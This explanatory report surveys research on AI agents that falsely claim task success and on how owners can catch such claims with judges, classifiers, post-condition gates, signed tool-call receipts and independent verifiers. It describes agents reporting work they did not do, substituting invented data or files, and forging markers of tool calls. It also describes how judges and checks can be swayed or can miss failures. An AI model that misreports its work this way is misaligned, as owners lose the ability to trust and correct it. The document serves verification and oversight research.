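Some false reports look much more like mistakes. Yang and colleagues describe a programming agent that had to make sure new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all had the same indexes. Two tests passed, and the agent reported, "All tasks complete." But its code skipped the indexes whenever a table's keys were already in the required form. The agent had written that code, so the evidence was in its context, but noticing the problem required working out a case that the tests did not cover, and human programmers miss such cases too.

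The case that a false report is deceptive is stronger when the model recognises the problem before it makes the claim. In *Trilemma* (2026), an agent represented an employee named Carol, who had described herself as "substantially underprepared" for a task. The agent's reasoning acknowledged that calling her strong at the task would contradict this, but concluded that doing so was "not a lie". This reasoning is better evidence than a confession because the model wrote it before anyone accused it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) classes pretending to have completed a task as a simple form of deception.

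Neither a mistake nor a knowing falsehood explains every case. A mistake is usually the better explanation when a tool hides a fault, because the agent may have no sign that anything went wrong. A mistake is unlikely when an agent creates a substitute file and describes it as the original. In many other reports, probably including many in Xu and colleagues' dataset, the agent had the evidence it needed to report accurately, but nothing shows why it didn't use it.

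An owner can catch a false report without knowing whether the agent is mistaken or lying. Either way, opening the mailbox on Proton's website would have shown that Ash's claim was false, and a record of tool calls that the agent can't edit is useful. The check should be stricter if the agent might be lying, because searching for a file by name won't reveal that a different file has been put in its place.

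Other remedies depend more on the cause. Clearer error messages help an agent that missed a failure, but not one that saw the failure and hid it. Changing the rewards used in training makes sense if agents claim success because training rewards it, but it won't reveal a fault that a tool concealed. Asking an agent to base its report on evidence works only if the model has registered the evidence and uses it when asked. Fayyazi and colleagues tried such an instruction on four models, after measuring how well a probe could detect the decisive fact in each model's activations. The instruction helped most in Muse Glimmer, where the fact was easiest to detect. In gpt-oss, where the probe could barely detect the fact, the instruction made matters worse by leading the model to claim more often that it had followed the rules.

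## How can an independent check catch a false report?

An owner who doubts an agent's report needs evidence beyond the agent's word. That evidence is stronger when it depends less on the agent's text and more on the system itself. If an agent reports that last night's backup ran, the owner could check in several ways, from weakest to strongest: reread the agent's summary, read the transcript of the run, look up the agent's commands in the harness's log, list the files in the backup folder, or restore the backup on a spare machine.

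| Evidence about the backup | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | What the agent claims | Anything the agent got wrong or left out |
| The transcript | A conflict between the claim and the tool output the model received | Misleading output, or output that the harness shortened |
| The harness's log of tool calls | Whether the copy command ran, and exactly what it returned | A command that returned success without copying the data |
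| A direct read of the backup folder | Whether the file exists, with its size and date | A damaged or incomplete file |
| A restore on a spare machine | Whether the copy is usable | Missing records, if nobody compares the result with the original |

The harness's log is enough to expose an action that never happened, such as o3's phone calls. It would not expose the empty backup created when the export fails but the compression program succeeds, because the log would show an exit code of 0. Checking the backup file directly might expose the failure if the owner noticed how small the file was. Restoring the backup would expose it because the restored database would be empty.

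A more direct check isn't always more reliable. Reading directly from the wrong server is worse than reading an accurate log, and a test restore can succeed even if the backup is a month old. Requesting a web page from the machine that hosts it doesn't show that customers can reach it. Some checks can also do damage. Testing a backup by restoring it over a live database would erase everything newer than the backup.

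### Screenshots and stored state

The advantage of reading the state over looking at a run is clearest for desktop software. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 tasks in 33 applications, with programs that check the result by reading saved files, settings and application databases. For 120 finished runs, the researchers compared these programs with an LLM judge that used the same checklist but read the agent's reasoning and actions and looked at selected screenshots. The programs agreed with human reviewers on 113 runs (94%), and the judge agreed with them on 95 (79%). The tasks concern users' documents and settings more than the agent's own machine.

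The judge tended to miss errors that are tiny on a screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) describes an evaluator that doesn't rely on screenshots alone, because they may not show settings or file data. Before checking anything, it writes down post-conditions, which are statements that must be true if the task is complete. For a backup, a post-condition might be that a file dated last night exists and contains as many customer records as the live database did at 2 a.m.

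Programs that read the state can be wrong too. An AI agent wrote the checkers for *OpenComputer*, and in 76 of 450 trial runs the researchers traced errors to the checkers rather than to the agent doing the task. An automatic procedure repaired 68 of these, and the checkers' agreement with humans rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. More than half of their lead over the judge therefore came from repairs. There may have been more than 76 errors, because the procedure looked for runs where the checker disagreed with an LLM evaluator and so would have missed any mistake that both made.

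Some errors appear only when someone repeats the work. For example, a transcript may look fine even though the agent ran its calculation on toy data. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which evaluates agents on research tasks, gives its judge a command line and instructions to rerun small calculations when a claim looks suspicious. The equivalent check for infrastructure is restoring a backup. No published study appears to compare how many false reports about an agent's machine each kind of evidence catches.

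### LLM judges that read transcripts

Transcripts are easy to check in bulk, because another model can read thousands of them without access to the system. Advani tested this on about 300 of the customer-service runs from tau2-bench. The five judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, with a confidence level, under five conditions:

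- It read the full transcript.
- It read the transcript without the agent's final message.
- It worked through a checklist before answering.
- It saw only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results.
- It went through the transcript turn by turn.

Advani measured how well each judge separated false successes from true ones using AUROC, the same measure as the AUC reported for MCAIR's probe, where 0.5 is chance. No judge exceeded 0.64 under any condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.64 on transcripts without the agent's final message and 0.58 on full transcripts. Three of the judges also received the benchmark's task specification, including the expected actions, and the best of them scored 0.63, so not knowing what the agent was supposed to do doesn't explain the poor results.

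Advani also compared false successes with honest failures. Both groups had failed, so a perfect judge would find them equally suspicious and score about 0.5. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, which means that they usually found an honest failure more suspicious than a false success. Confident wording swayed them, but it can't be the whole explanation, because this range includes the conditions that removed the final message or all of the agent's prose. The judges may also have taken a smooth series of tool calls as a sign of success.

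Advani reports a similar failure on AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's calls to simulated apps and scored at most 0.54. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every run in that test had failed, and a judge that correctly marked them all as failures would also have scored about 0.5.

### What word frequencies can detect

Simple classifiers did better on the customer-service runs. They counted words and two-word phrases, gave more weight to the less common ones, and learned from labelled runs which ones were associated with false success. Their AUC was about 0.83 on tasks that were not in the training data and about 0.91 on runs from models that were not in it. A classifier takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

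But classifiers trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70. They had learned which words accompany problems in one business and had not learned how to tell whether a refund exists. Adding 100 labelled false successes and 100 labelled honest failures from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's score to 0.83. An owner who wanted a classifier for backup reports would need a similar set of labelled examples, and confirmed false reports about backups are hard to find.

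Advani's labelling of the runs may also have helped the classifiers. He identified false successes by phrases such as "has been", which were also among the strongest signals in one classifier. He did not select the true successes by their wording. The effect is probably small, because a classifier that never saw the final message still scored 0.92, compared with 0.93 for one that saw only that message. Both scores come from an easier test, in which the training data could include other runs of the same tasks.

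On AppWorld, the classifiers reached 0.95 in separating failed runs that the agent had recorded as "success" from failed runs that it had recorded as "fail". This result has little practical use, because an owner can read what the agent recorded in the database field.

### Choosing which reports to check

A classifier can't establish that a report is false, but it can help an owner decide which reports to check first. Suppose 1,000 runs end in either a true or a false success. At the rate in Advani's customer-service data, about 70 are false. The classifier ranks the runs by suspicion, and the owner investigates the top of the list:

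| Runs flagged | False successes caught | False successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 34 | 14 |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 200 | 62 | 8 | 138 |

Flagging 100 runs catches 50 of the 70 false successes, so half of the investigations are unnecessary. Flagging another 100 catches only 12 more. If the owner stops at 100, about 2.2% of the remaining 900 reports are still false, down from 7%. That rate might be acceptable for restaurant bookings, but probably not for the only copy of a company's accounts.

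The classifier will probably do worse on new kinds of task. Together, the three rows imply an AUC of about 0.91 or higher, so they can't come from the test on unseen tasks, where the same classifier scored 0.83. If the suspicion scores of true and false successes followed bell curves of equal width, then at an AUC of 0.83 about 32 of the first 100 flagged would be false successes, rather than 50.

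Advani also reports that the classifier caught 72% of false successes by flagging 10% of runs, while the best judge caught 13%. These figures come from sets of runs with different proportions of false successes. The judge's recall and precision imply that nearly half of its runs were false successes, so even a perfect judge could catch little more than a fifth of them by flagging 10% of runs. AUC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on that proportion. On the judges' set of runs, the classifier had an AUC of 0.83 and the best judge 0.64.

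### Judges that can query the system

Advani's judges are older than current models, and none of them could inspect the system. Newer work gives judges tools. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines this kind of judge as one that bases its verdict on the results of explicit checks. Such a judge might open a file or query a database before deciding.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, measured how much this helps by running the same models as judges with and without tools. Their 516 runs covered web research, files, databases and office documents, not the agents' own infrastructure. The scores are F1, which combines the share of successful runs that a judge approves with the share of its approvals that are correct:

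| Task type (F1, %) | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| All types | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools raised both models' scores by about 13 points overall, but by much less on database runs. If half of those runs were successful, a judge that approved every one would score 67 on them, about the same as GPT-5 mini with tools. Tools also didn't make up for every difference between models, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 overall without them, more than GPT-5 mini with them.

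More tool use generally improved the verdicts. DeepSeek-V3.2's scores rose when Shi and colleagues raised the limit on how many steps it could take, with the largest gains at low limits. Extra reasoning helped less. GPT-5 mini did better at medium reasoning effort than at low, but high effort brought no further gain overall.

A judge can also gather the right evidence and then disregard it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files after an agent had finished. Across roughly 980 runs, the judges were right between 70.5% and 76.3% of the time. The researchers then added a note claiming that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion to the judge's. The note led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reverse 11% of its correct verdicts, Qwen3-235B 24%, gpt-oss-120b 28% and Claude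 Opus 4.7 38%.

In one run, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there, but failed the run because a note claimed that an expert had found the agent did not succeed. When the two Claude judges reversed a verdict, it was usually in this way. A panel of three models classified the reversals and found that the judge had reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note in 67% of Sonnet's overturned verdicts and 75% of Opus's. Opus 4.7 was on the panel and broke ties, so it helped to classify its own reversals.

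Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four judges without the note, but the note also misled it most easily, so an owner can't choose a judge on accuracy alone. Even a weak hint, a remark from someone who admitted to having "only skimmed" the run, overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

An agent's own claim of success could influence a judge in a similar way. Brown and colleagues didn't test this directly, but they found that the note still had about half its effect when placed among the agent's messages mid-run. A judge could avoid the problem by querying the system before reading the agent's report. Warning the judge not to trust earlier reviews also helped. For Sonnet 4.6, one added sentence cut the overturned correct verdicts from 18% to 5%. But the warning also reduced the benefit of correct notes, which led the judge to fix 30% of its wrong verdicts without the warning and 12%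 with it.

### What happens when the check shares a source with the agent

A check is independent to the extent that it can be right when the agent is wrong. The effect of losing independence is easy to calculate. Suppose 7% of an agent's success reports are false, as in Advani's data, and a check misses 5% of the false ones. All the other figures in this example are invented. The share of reports that are false and still pass is:

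0.07 × 0.05 = 0.0035, or 0.35%

Now suppose that in a fifth of the false cases, the check relies on the same wrong source as the agent, such as a log line that a script writes whether or not the copy succeeds. The check misses all of those cases, plus 5% of the rest:

0.07 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.0168, or about 1.7%

With a shared source, 168 false reports in 10,000 get through instead of 35, nearly five times as many, and 140 of the 168 come from that source. Even if the check caught every other false report, those 140 would still get through. Adding a second check that reads the same log would leave about 141. A second check that uses a different source, such as a trial restore, would leave about 8 if it also missed 5% of false reports and its misses were independent of the first check's.

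A check by a different model isn't independent if that model reads the same log. Direct access to the system isn't always enough either, because the judge may examine only the data that the agent created. In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, an agent had to analyse a company database with 300,024 employees, but it created tables with 12 invented rows and analysed those. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. When a note claimed that the work was complete, the judge saw the real tables in a list but never queried them. It counted the 12 rows in the agent's table and rated the work 95% complete.

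Some checking systems have a similar weakness built in. *VeriCUA* (2026) sends a second agent to look for evidence that a task is complete. If the second agent returns no matching screenshot, the system instructs its judge to decide from the original agent's screenshots. But if a backup is missing, the owner may need to know that the second agent couldn't find the file.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a check that starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, and queries the system only if the history of the run is inconclusive. This saves work, but a convincing screenshot can end the check before it queries the system.

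Separate access may also discourage false reports. Advani suggests this may be why false successes were so rare in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the phone. He treats this as a hypothesis because only one domain allowed such a check.

### Why silence does not mean that all is well

Many owners ask the agent to look things over regularly and tell them if something is wrong, rather than checking individual reports themselves. OpenClaw, the program that ran Ash and Jarvis, has a feature for this called the heartbeat. According to Shapira and colleagues, it prompted the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist. If nothing needed attention, the agent replied with a fixed "OK" message, which OpenClaw hid from the owner. The heartbeat's purpose, according to OpenClaw's documentation, is to raise problems "without spamming you".

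On a good day, the agent produces 48 of these messages and the owner sees none. The owner also sees none if the scheduler stops at midnight and the agent produces no messages, or if the agent skips the checklist and replies "OK" anyway, so the owner can't tell these cases apart.

Heartbeats and scheduled jobs were both unreliable in the two-week study. People had to notice the failure and restart the job, or message the agent and ask it to check its email. An OpenClaw update on 10 February 2026, during the study, fixed part of the problem.

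Alerts can also fail to arrive. OpenClaw's documentation lists "none" as the default destination for heartbeat messages, so an owner who never changed this setting might not receive a warning even if the agent wrote one. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, these checks have since become ordinary scheduled jobs with a history of past runs. The history shows the owner whether a check ran, but not whether the agent's "OK" was correct.

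A safer arrangement is for a monitor on another machine to alert the owner whenever 30 minutes pass without a message from the agent. This catches a stopped scheduler, a crashed machine or a broken network connection. The message should include a measurement, such as the date and size of the newest backup, because a bare "OK" is just another status report from the agent.

### When the check takes place

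A check shows the state of the system only at the moment it runs. An owner who lists the backup folder at 2:05 a.m. may find a file that the job is still writing. An owner who looks at noon may find nothing because a cleanup job deleted the backup at 11 a.m., and may wrongly conclude that the agent's 3 a.m. report was false. Both the report and the check need a timestamp, and the check is stronger evidence about the report when the two times are closer together.

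The check can also change what it measures. Before running its checkers, the *OpenComputer* harness tries to save the open document in applications where this matters. This is reasonable for measuring whether an agent can edit a spreadsheet, but if the agent falsely claims to have saved its work, the harness may save it and make the claim look true.

Rebuilding the system later has a similar drawback. The judges in *AJ-Bench* inspected copies of files and databases that the researchers had made by repeating the agents' actions. This works for a benchmark with stable starting conditions. On a real server, a backup might have failed because the disk was full that night, but repeating the same commands a day later could produce a good copy.

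Repeated checks help catch intermittent faults if the timing of the checks is unrelated to the fault. Suppose a service keeps crashing and is active for only 20 seconds of every minute. A single check at a random moment has a one in three chance of finding it active. Three checks at unrelated times would all find it active only about 4% of the time. But three checks exactly a minute apart would hit the same point in the cycle, so they would still all find it active one time in three.

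## Which system designs reduce false reports?

Suppose an owner asks an agent to back up a customer database, upgrade the server's operating system and restart the server. The agent runs a backup script that exports and compresses the data. The export fails because its password has expired, but the script discards the error message, leaves a valid 20-byte compressed file with no data in it and returns an exit code of 0. The agent then upgrades and restarts the server and writes, "I backed up the database, upgraded the server and restarted it. Everything is running."

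Only the claim about the backup is false, and it does no harm until the upgrade damages the database and the owner finds nothing to restore. No output the agent received showed a failure, so a more honest model would probably have written the same message. The remedies here are changes to the software around the model.

### Letting a check decide when the task is complete

An ordinary harness lets the model decide when a task is over. A post-condition gate takes that decision away from it:

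1. Before the agent starts, a person or a program writes down what must be true of the system at the end, and by when.
2. The agent does the work and reports that it has finished.
3. A separate program reads the state of the system and returns one of three results: confirmed, refuted or unknown.
4. The harness passes on the claim of completion only if the result is "confirmed". Otherwise it sends the agent back to work, waits and checks again, or tells the user that the task is unverified.

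"Unknown" covers cases where the program couldn't read enough to decide. If the machine that runs test restores is offline, a gate with only two results has to pass or fail the backup without testing it, so it could reject a good backup or accept an empty one.

Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested such a gate on Onedata, a live service that presents storage at several independent sites as one system. Seven models had to copy a file to a named site or delete a file from every site. Although the files belonged to users, the task depended on the state of the storage, so this test is closer to infrastructure than one on bookings or refunds. Changes take time to spread between sites, so Onedata can accept a request long before the file arrives. The post-condition for a copy was that the file reached its expected size at the target site within 30 seconds.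 A program outside the agent's session checked this every three seconds.

The researchers first ran the agents without the gate and compared several ways of deciding whether a task was complete. These figures come from 56 copies and 56 deletions, with no deliberate faults:

| What decides that the task is complete | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
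|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| Successful calls and normal health signals | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| An LLM judge reading the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One reading of the state when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Agents claimed to have completed 45 copies, and 21 of those claims (47%) were false. The judge accepted no failures, but it also accepted none of the 40 successful deletions, so an owner would learn little from its rejections. A single reading worked well for copies but badly for deletions, since it can be taken while the service is halfway through a change.

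In 20 of the 21 false reports about copies, the agent had checked something before reporting. Six agents saw that the target was empty and reported success anyway. Five assumed the file had arrived because the transfer job had been accepted, and four read the total size of the parent folder instead of the size of the file. In five cases the file arrived, but too late (elsewhere the paper counts four late arrivals). An instruction to check the result would have done little to help agents that had already checked the wrong thing or ignored what they found.

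With the gate switched on, 159 of 162 runs ended in a confirmed completion, and the other three ended with an explicit statement that the task was unverified. Later readings contradicted none of the 159, but they tested the same condition as the gate, so they show only that the state lasted. A file of the right length with the wrong contents would have passed both the gate and the later readings.

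The gate also helped agents complete the work. In the 56 gated copies without a deliberate fault, 29 first attempts failed, but all 29 eventually succeeded, 16 after the agent tried again and 13 after a further check. Some agents had given a site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the call but did nothing, so the harness supplied the identifier for the next attempt.

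For the two Claude models, the gate added 5% to 17% to the cost of running the model. Checking 100 open tasks at once took about a third of one processor core. Writing the conditions is probably the larger burden, and the researchers did this for only two types of task.

In a separate comparison, telling the agent the condition in advance also reduced failed copies, from 23 to 8 out of 56, but agents still reported 6 of those 8 as complete. The check is therefore still needed when agents have better information, such as the documentation Replit gave its agent.

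*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) supports the general finding and extends it to false fault reports by including tools that return an error when the requested state already holds. Across 144 matched pairs of runs, post-condition checks reduced incorrect final claims by 0.28 on the paper's pooled score (95% interval 0.18 to 0.38). The benefit varied by model, and one GPT model gained nothing because it already reported cautiously enough to avoid these errors.

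### How a gate can miss the failure

A gate can check every action and still miss that the task failed. *RUIBench* (2026), which studies agents that control robots, added checks after each grasp and each placement. The share of failed runs in which the agent claimed completion fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, or to 75.0% when the software also retried failed actions. These percentages match 14, 13 and 12 of 16 runs, so each drop may be a single run. For the server, a gate that checked whether each command returned 0 would likewise test only the actions, and every command would pass.

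Letting an agent record its own status is also risky. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that in 35 of 45 failed command-line tasks, the agent had certified its own work. In three cases the agent noticed a discrepancy but blamed something else, such as a fault in its own test, and the benchmark's grader later failed the work on that same point. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) looked at programming agents that set a "verified" flag themselves. In one set of runs, its audit resolved only 32 of 3,032 flags (22 as supported and 10 as contradicted), so nearly all of them still needed checking.

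Some gates only remind the agent to check its work. One prompt in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tells the agent to run what it changed and to say "unverified" if it can't. The harness then accepts the agent's next attempt to stop, even if the agent has done neither.

A gate may also run at the wrong times. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a checker that returns true, false or unknown after an ambiguous response such as a timeout. The software repeats the action only if the checker returns false. In simulated customer and invoice tasks with frequent faults, this cut the share of runs with a duplicated action from 72% and 76%, respectively, to 20%. Not repeating an action when the result is unknown is a good rule, since a second restore or deletion can do harm. But the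 algorithm skips the check when a tool reports success, so it would not have checked the backup, whose script returned 0.

They warn that a condition that checks only whether something exists will accept a partial result, such as an invoice row without its amount. The 20-byte backup file would also pass such a check.

### Why a text marker is not a receipt

A gate covers only conditions that someone thought of beforehand. An agent may claim that it ran a test or closed a ticket when nobody wrote a condition to check that. Verifying such claims requires a record of the agent's actions that the model cannot produce itself.

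*The Safety Feature That Taught an LLM to Lie*, a TechNewsWorld article by Avi Cavale, founder of the AI development platform Quarterback, describes an agent that, in long programming sessions, began to report actions it had not taken. It wrote that issue #377 was closed, but it had called no tool and the issue was still open. The developers suspected that the agent's shortened history kept descriptions of past actions without evidence for them, so they added a line to each summarised turn listing the tools the agent had called.

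After seeing many of these lines, the model started writing them itself without calling the tools. The harness then added the false turns to the history, where they looked exactly like the real ones and gave the model more examples to copy. According to Cavale, the solution was to rely on the separate channel through which a model requests tools, because the harness records those requests regardless of what the model writes in its message.

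The account gives no date, model name or counts, so it can't show how common this is. "Taught" is also imprecise, because the model copied a pattern in its context and nobody had retrained it. But the argument against such markers holds even if the problem is rare, because a marker that a model can type looks the same whether or not the tool ran.

### Signed receipts

Some systems use receipts, which are signed records of tool calls. The software that runs a tool call records the tool, the inputs, the result and the time, and signs the record with a secret key that the model never receives. The signature is computed from the record and the key, so altering the record without the key makes the signature invalid. After the model writes its message, a program compares the message's claims with the receipts.

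Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, tested this on 1,800 artificial agent replies, mostly about things like emails and prices, and planted an error in 1,200 of them. The system detected 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing and 87.6% of wrong counts. It wrongly flagged 4% of the clean replies and added about 12 milliseconds. Basu puts the overall detection rate at 91%, but the rates for the six equally common types of error average 87%.

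The published formula for Basu's receipts signs a hash (a short fingerprint) of the tool's output, but not the separate field for the number of results. Someone with access to the stored receipts could therefore change that number without invalidating the signature. The model doesn't have this access, but an administrator might.

In *Epistemic Guard*, Maxwell (2026) puts the software that signs receipts for tool calls in a separate process between the agent and its tools. The tools connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. Each receipt records whether the call returned a normal result, returned a tool error, was rejected by the tool before running, or crashed partway through. The software rejected all 200 receipts that Maxwell had altered.

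Matching prose to receipts was much less reliable. In 60 live runs, the system caught 25 of the 26 replies with unsupported claims, but it also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones. Seven of these false alarms came from honest reports of failure, in the form "attempted X, but failed". When the system flags a reply, it asks the agent to rewrite it. Maxwell considers an unnecessary rewrite a smaller problem than a missed fabrication. That seems right for most replies, but asking an agent to revise a true report of failure could produce a false one. The test did not measure whether this happens.

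Both authors tested their own software. Their results are good evidence that receipts can expose an invented tool call, but weaker evidence of how well the systems would work on other people's servers.

Like any log of tool calls, a valid receipt shows only what the tool returned, which both authors acknowledge can be false. Maxwell's guarantee also holds only if the agent can't act outside the recording process, for instance through direct access to a command line. The command line is often the main tool for an agent that manages servers, so the recorder has to run those commands too. Even then, the receipt for a script shows that the script ran, but not whether each step inside it worked.

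### A verifier with its own access

A program can check the backup's contents, but someone has to write one for each kind of task. A second agent can instead work from the user's instruction alone. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses such a verifier for desktop work such as spreadsheets and calendars. When the main agent says it has finished, the verifier receives the instruction and access to the machine, but none of the main agent's messages. It must find the result itself and may not rely on a side file that the main agent created. If the verifier rejects the work, the main agent tries again, up to three rounds.

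In one run, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A complete copy was in the downloads folder, but the verifier checked the calendar's storage and found only eight.

Removing the verifier lowered the share of fully successful tasks from 26.9% to 23.1%, or about four tasks out of 108. Its final verdicts were very uneven in quality:

| Verifier's final verdict | Fully successful tasks | Flawed tasks |
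|---|---|---|
| Pass | 28 | 68 |
| Reject | 1 | 8 |

The verifier's rejections were nearly always right, but 71% of its passes went to flawed work. The StateAct paper attributes only 14 of the wrong passes to defects that the verifier should have caught, such as a file in the wrong place. In most of the rest, which involved wrong values or misread instructions, the verifier read the same source the same way as the agent and reached the same wrong answer. An "independently verified" message after each pass would have misled users most of the time.

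Infrastructure may suit this kind of verifier better, since many of the questions are about whether something exists, where it is and when it last changed, but nobody measured that here. The verifier could also run shell commands, so on a real server the owner would need to give it a read-only account. An instruction not to make changes would work only if the verifier, which is also a model, followed it.

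*Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes two further conditions for a verifier. The verifier must confirm that the agent made the change during the task, so that last month's backup doesn't count as last night's, and that protected parts of the system stayed the same. A backup job that fills the disk and stops another service would meet the first condition but not the second. The proposal relies on fresh screenshots, which can't show most of what matters in a backup.

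*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) describes another read-only gate, which withholds completion when the evidence is weak. It is an architecture paper and doesn't compare runs with and without the gate.

### What the telecom tasks suggest

In Advani's customer-service runs, false successes made up 3% of failures in telecom, where the simulated customer could inspect the system, and 45% or more in the other two domains. If the customer's access explains the difference, such access prevents false reports as well as exposing them.

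Neither chance nor ambiguous cases explain the low share of false successes among telecom failures. With 15 false successes in 442 failures, the true share is probably between 2% and 6% if the runs are independent. Another 18% of the failures were ambiguous, but counting all of them as false successes would raise the share only to about 21%.

But telecom differs from the other domains in more than the customer's access. A customer with a broken phone connection has to try things and report back, which gives the agent a reason to wait before it announces success. Wang, Wang and Wu likewise found that agents on telecom tasks mostly understated their progress. Agents may also hand difficult faults to a human more often in telecom, and Advani's labels count a handover as an honest failure. Honest failures made up 79% of the total in telecom, 38% in airline and 28% in retail. The phrases that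 marked a false success, such as those about refunds, also suit retail and airline tasks better than phone repairs.

The customer's access could reduce false reports by giving the agent new evidence, such as "I still have no signal," and a chance to correct itself. The agent might also make fewer false claims because it expects somebody to check. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Running the same telecom tasks with and without the customer's access would test whether that access reduces false reports. For now, the result is a reason to try the design on servers, but it can't be used to predict how much the design would help there.

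### Writing the status from the records

The weak point in both receipt systems was the step that compares a model's prose with records. A harness can avoid this step by writing the status itself. For each item, a program inserts the latest verified result into a fixed sentence, such as "Backup: confirmed by test restore at 02:31," or reports that there is no result. The model can still add an explanation in a separate part of the message, which the harness labels as written by the agent.

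There is little direct evidence for this design. The closest evidence comes from Basu's system, which lets the model write the message but labels its claims. On artificial replies with planted errors, claims labelled "fully verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and those labelled "unreliable" were correct 23.4% of the time.

A program can also attach a genuine record to the wrong claim. For example, an agent that manages two databases might attach a valid record of one to a statement about the other. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of swap with answers drawn from documents. Their receipt links the exact words of the claim, the passage that supports it, the version of the source and the steps of the run. When they moved claims between records, a system that stored citations and logs separately detected 18% of the swaps. Adding a shared run number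 raised this to 23%, and using the full receipt raised it to 99%. Checking a receipt took about half a millisecond.

These checks confirm that the pieces belong together, but not that the passage supports the claim. The researchers' simplest test for support accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the passage. It would accept "the backup did complete" when the passage reads "the backup did not complete", and it accepted all 16 claims that the researchers wrote to fool it. A stricter test that looks for contradictions still accepted 7% of unsupported claims, and 9% when the kinds of error were new to it. A fixed sentence whose number is filled in from a row count doesn't need a test for support.

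Generated text can include only information that someone built a field for, so an unexpected problem goes unreported unless the agent mentions it in its explanation. The text's accuracy also depends on the software that keeps the records. Hu and colleagues assume that this software is trustworthy, but an agent with full control of the machine might be able to change it.

### What remote attestation proves

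Remote attestation addresses that assumption. It lets one machine obtain signed evidence of what software another machine started. In a common form, the evidence comes from a security chip:

1. As the machine starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it, and sends the hash to the chip.
2. The chip folds each hash into a running value. Software can add to this value but can't set it back without a restart.
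3. A verifier on another machine sends a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the number together with the running value, using a key that never leaves the chip.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the value with the one it expects from approved software.

The random number prevents someone from replaying an old answer. If the check passes, the verifier has good evidence that a machine with that chip started the approved software. The check could confirm that the owner's server started the new operating system after the upgrade, even if the agent controlled everything the server displayed. If the measurement also covers the receipt software, it shows that the machine loaded the approved version of that software.

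The measurement does not show that the approved software works correctly. An unmodified receipt program would still sign the backup script's exit code of 0. The measurement is also taken when the software loads, so it may not change if an intruder later takes over the running program. It normally doesn't cover ordinary data, so it wouldn't show whether a backup file has any rows. The owner also has to update the list of approved values with every upgrade, or a correct upgrade will look like tampering.

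Signatures from AI companies serve a different purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how Anthropic signs blocks of Claude's reasoning and Google signs Gemini's reasoning and tool requests. Each company can use its signatures to confirm that the text came from its own model and that nobody altered it. Outsiders can't use them to verify where the text came from, and a signed request to run a backup doesn't show that the backup worked.

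### The backup with the checks in place

The owner of the customer database could combine most of these designs. She takes the shop offline at 2 a.m. so that the data stays the same during the work, and a program counts 48,210 customer rows. She then sets the conditions:

| Step | What must be true | How the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | A file created after 02:00 restores to 48,210 customer rows | It restores the file on a spare machine and counts the rows |
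| Upgrade | The server has started the new operating system | It asks for a signed measurement of the startup software |
| Restart | The server started after the upgrade, and the live database answers with 48,210 rows | It reads the start time, then queries the database twice from another machine, at irregular times |

The harness also blocks the upgrade until the verifier confirms the backup. Orzechowski and colleagues suggested such a gate between stages but did not test it. The gate matters because a check at the end would find the empty backup only after the risky upgrade had run.

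The agent runs the same script as before, and the software that runs it produces this receipt:

- Tool: backup script
- Started: 02:03:10
- Finished: 02:03:11
- Exit code: 0
- Error output: none
- Signature: valid

The receipt accurately proves that the agent ran the script, and it would have exposed an agent that only claimed to have run it. The verifier then restores the file on the spare machine. The restore command also returns 0, because an empty file contains nothing that could cause an error. Only the row count reveals the problem, and the verifier records "refuted: 0 of 48,210 rows" at 02:06.

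The owner's two possible messages now look like this:

| | Message to the owner |
|---|---|
| Without the design, after the upgrade | "I backed up the database, upgraded the server and restarted it. Everything is running." |
| With the design, before the upgrade | "Backup: failed. A test restore at 02:06 contained 0 of 48,210 rows. Upgrade: not started. Restart: not started." |

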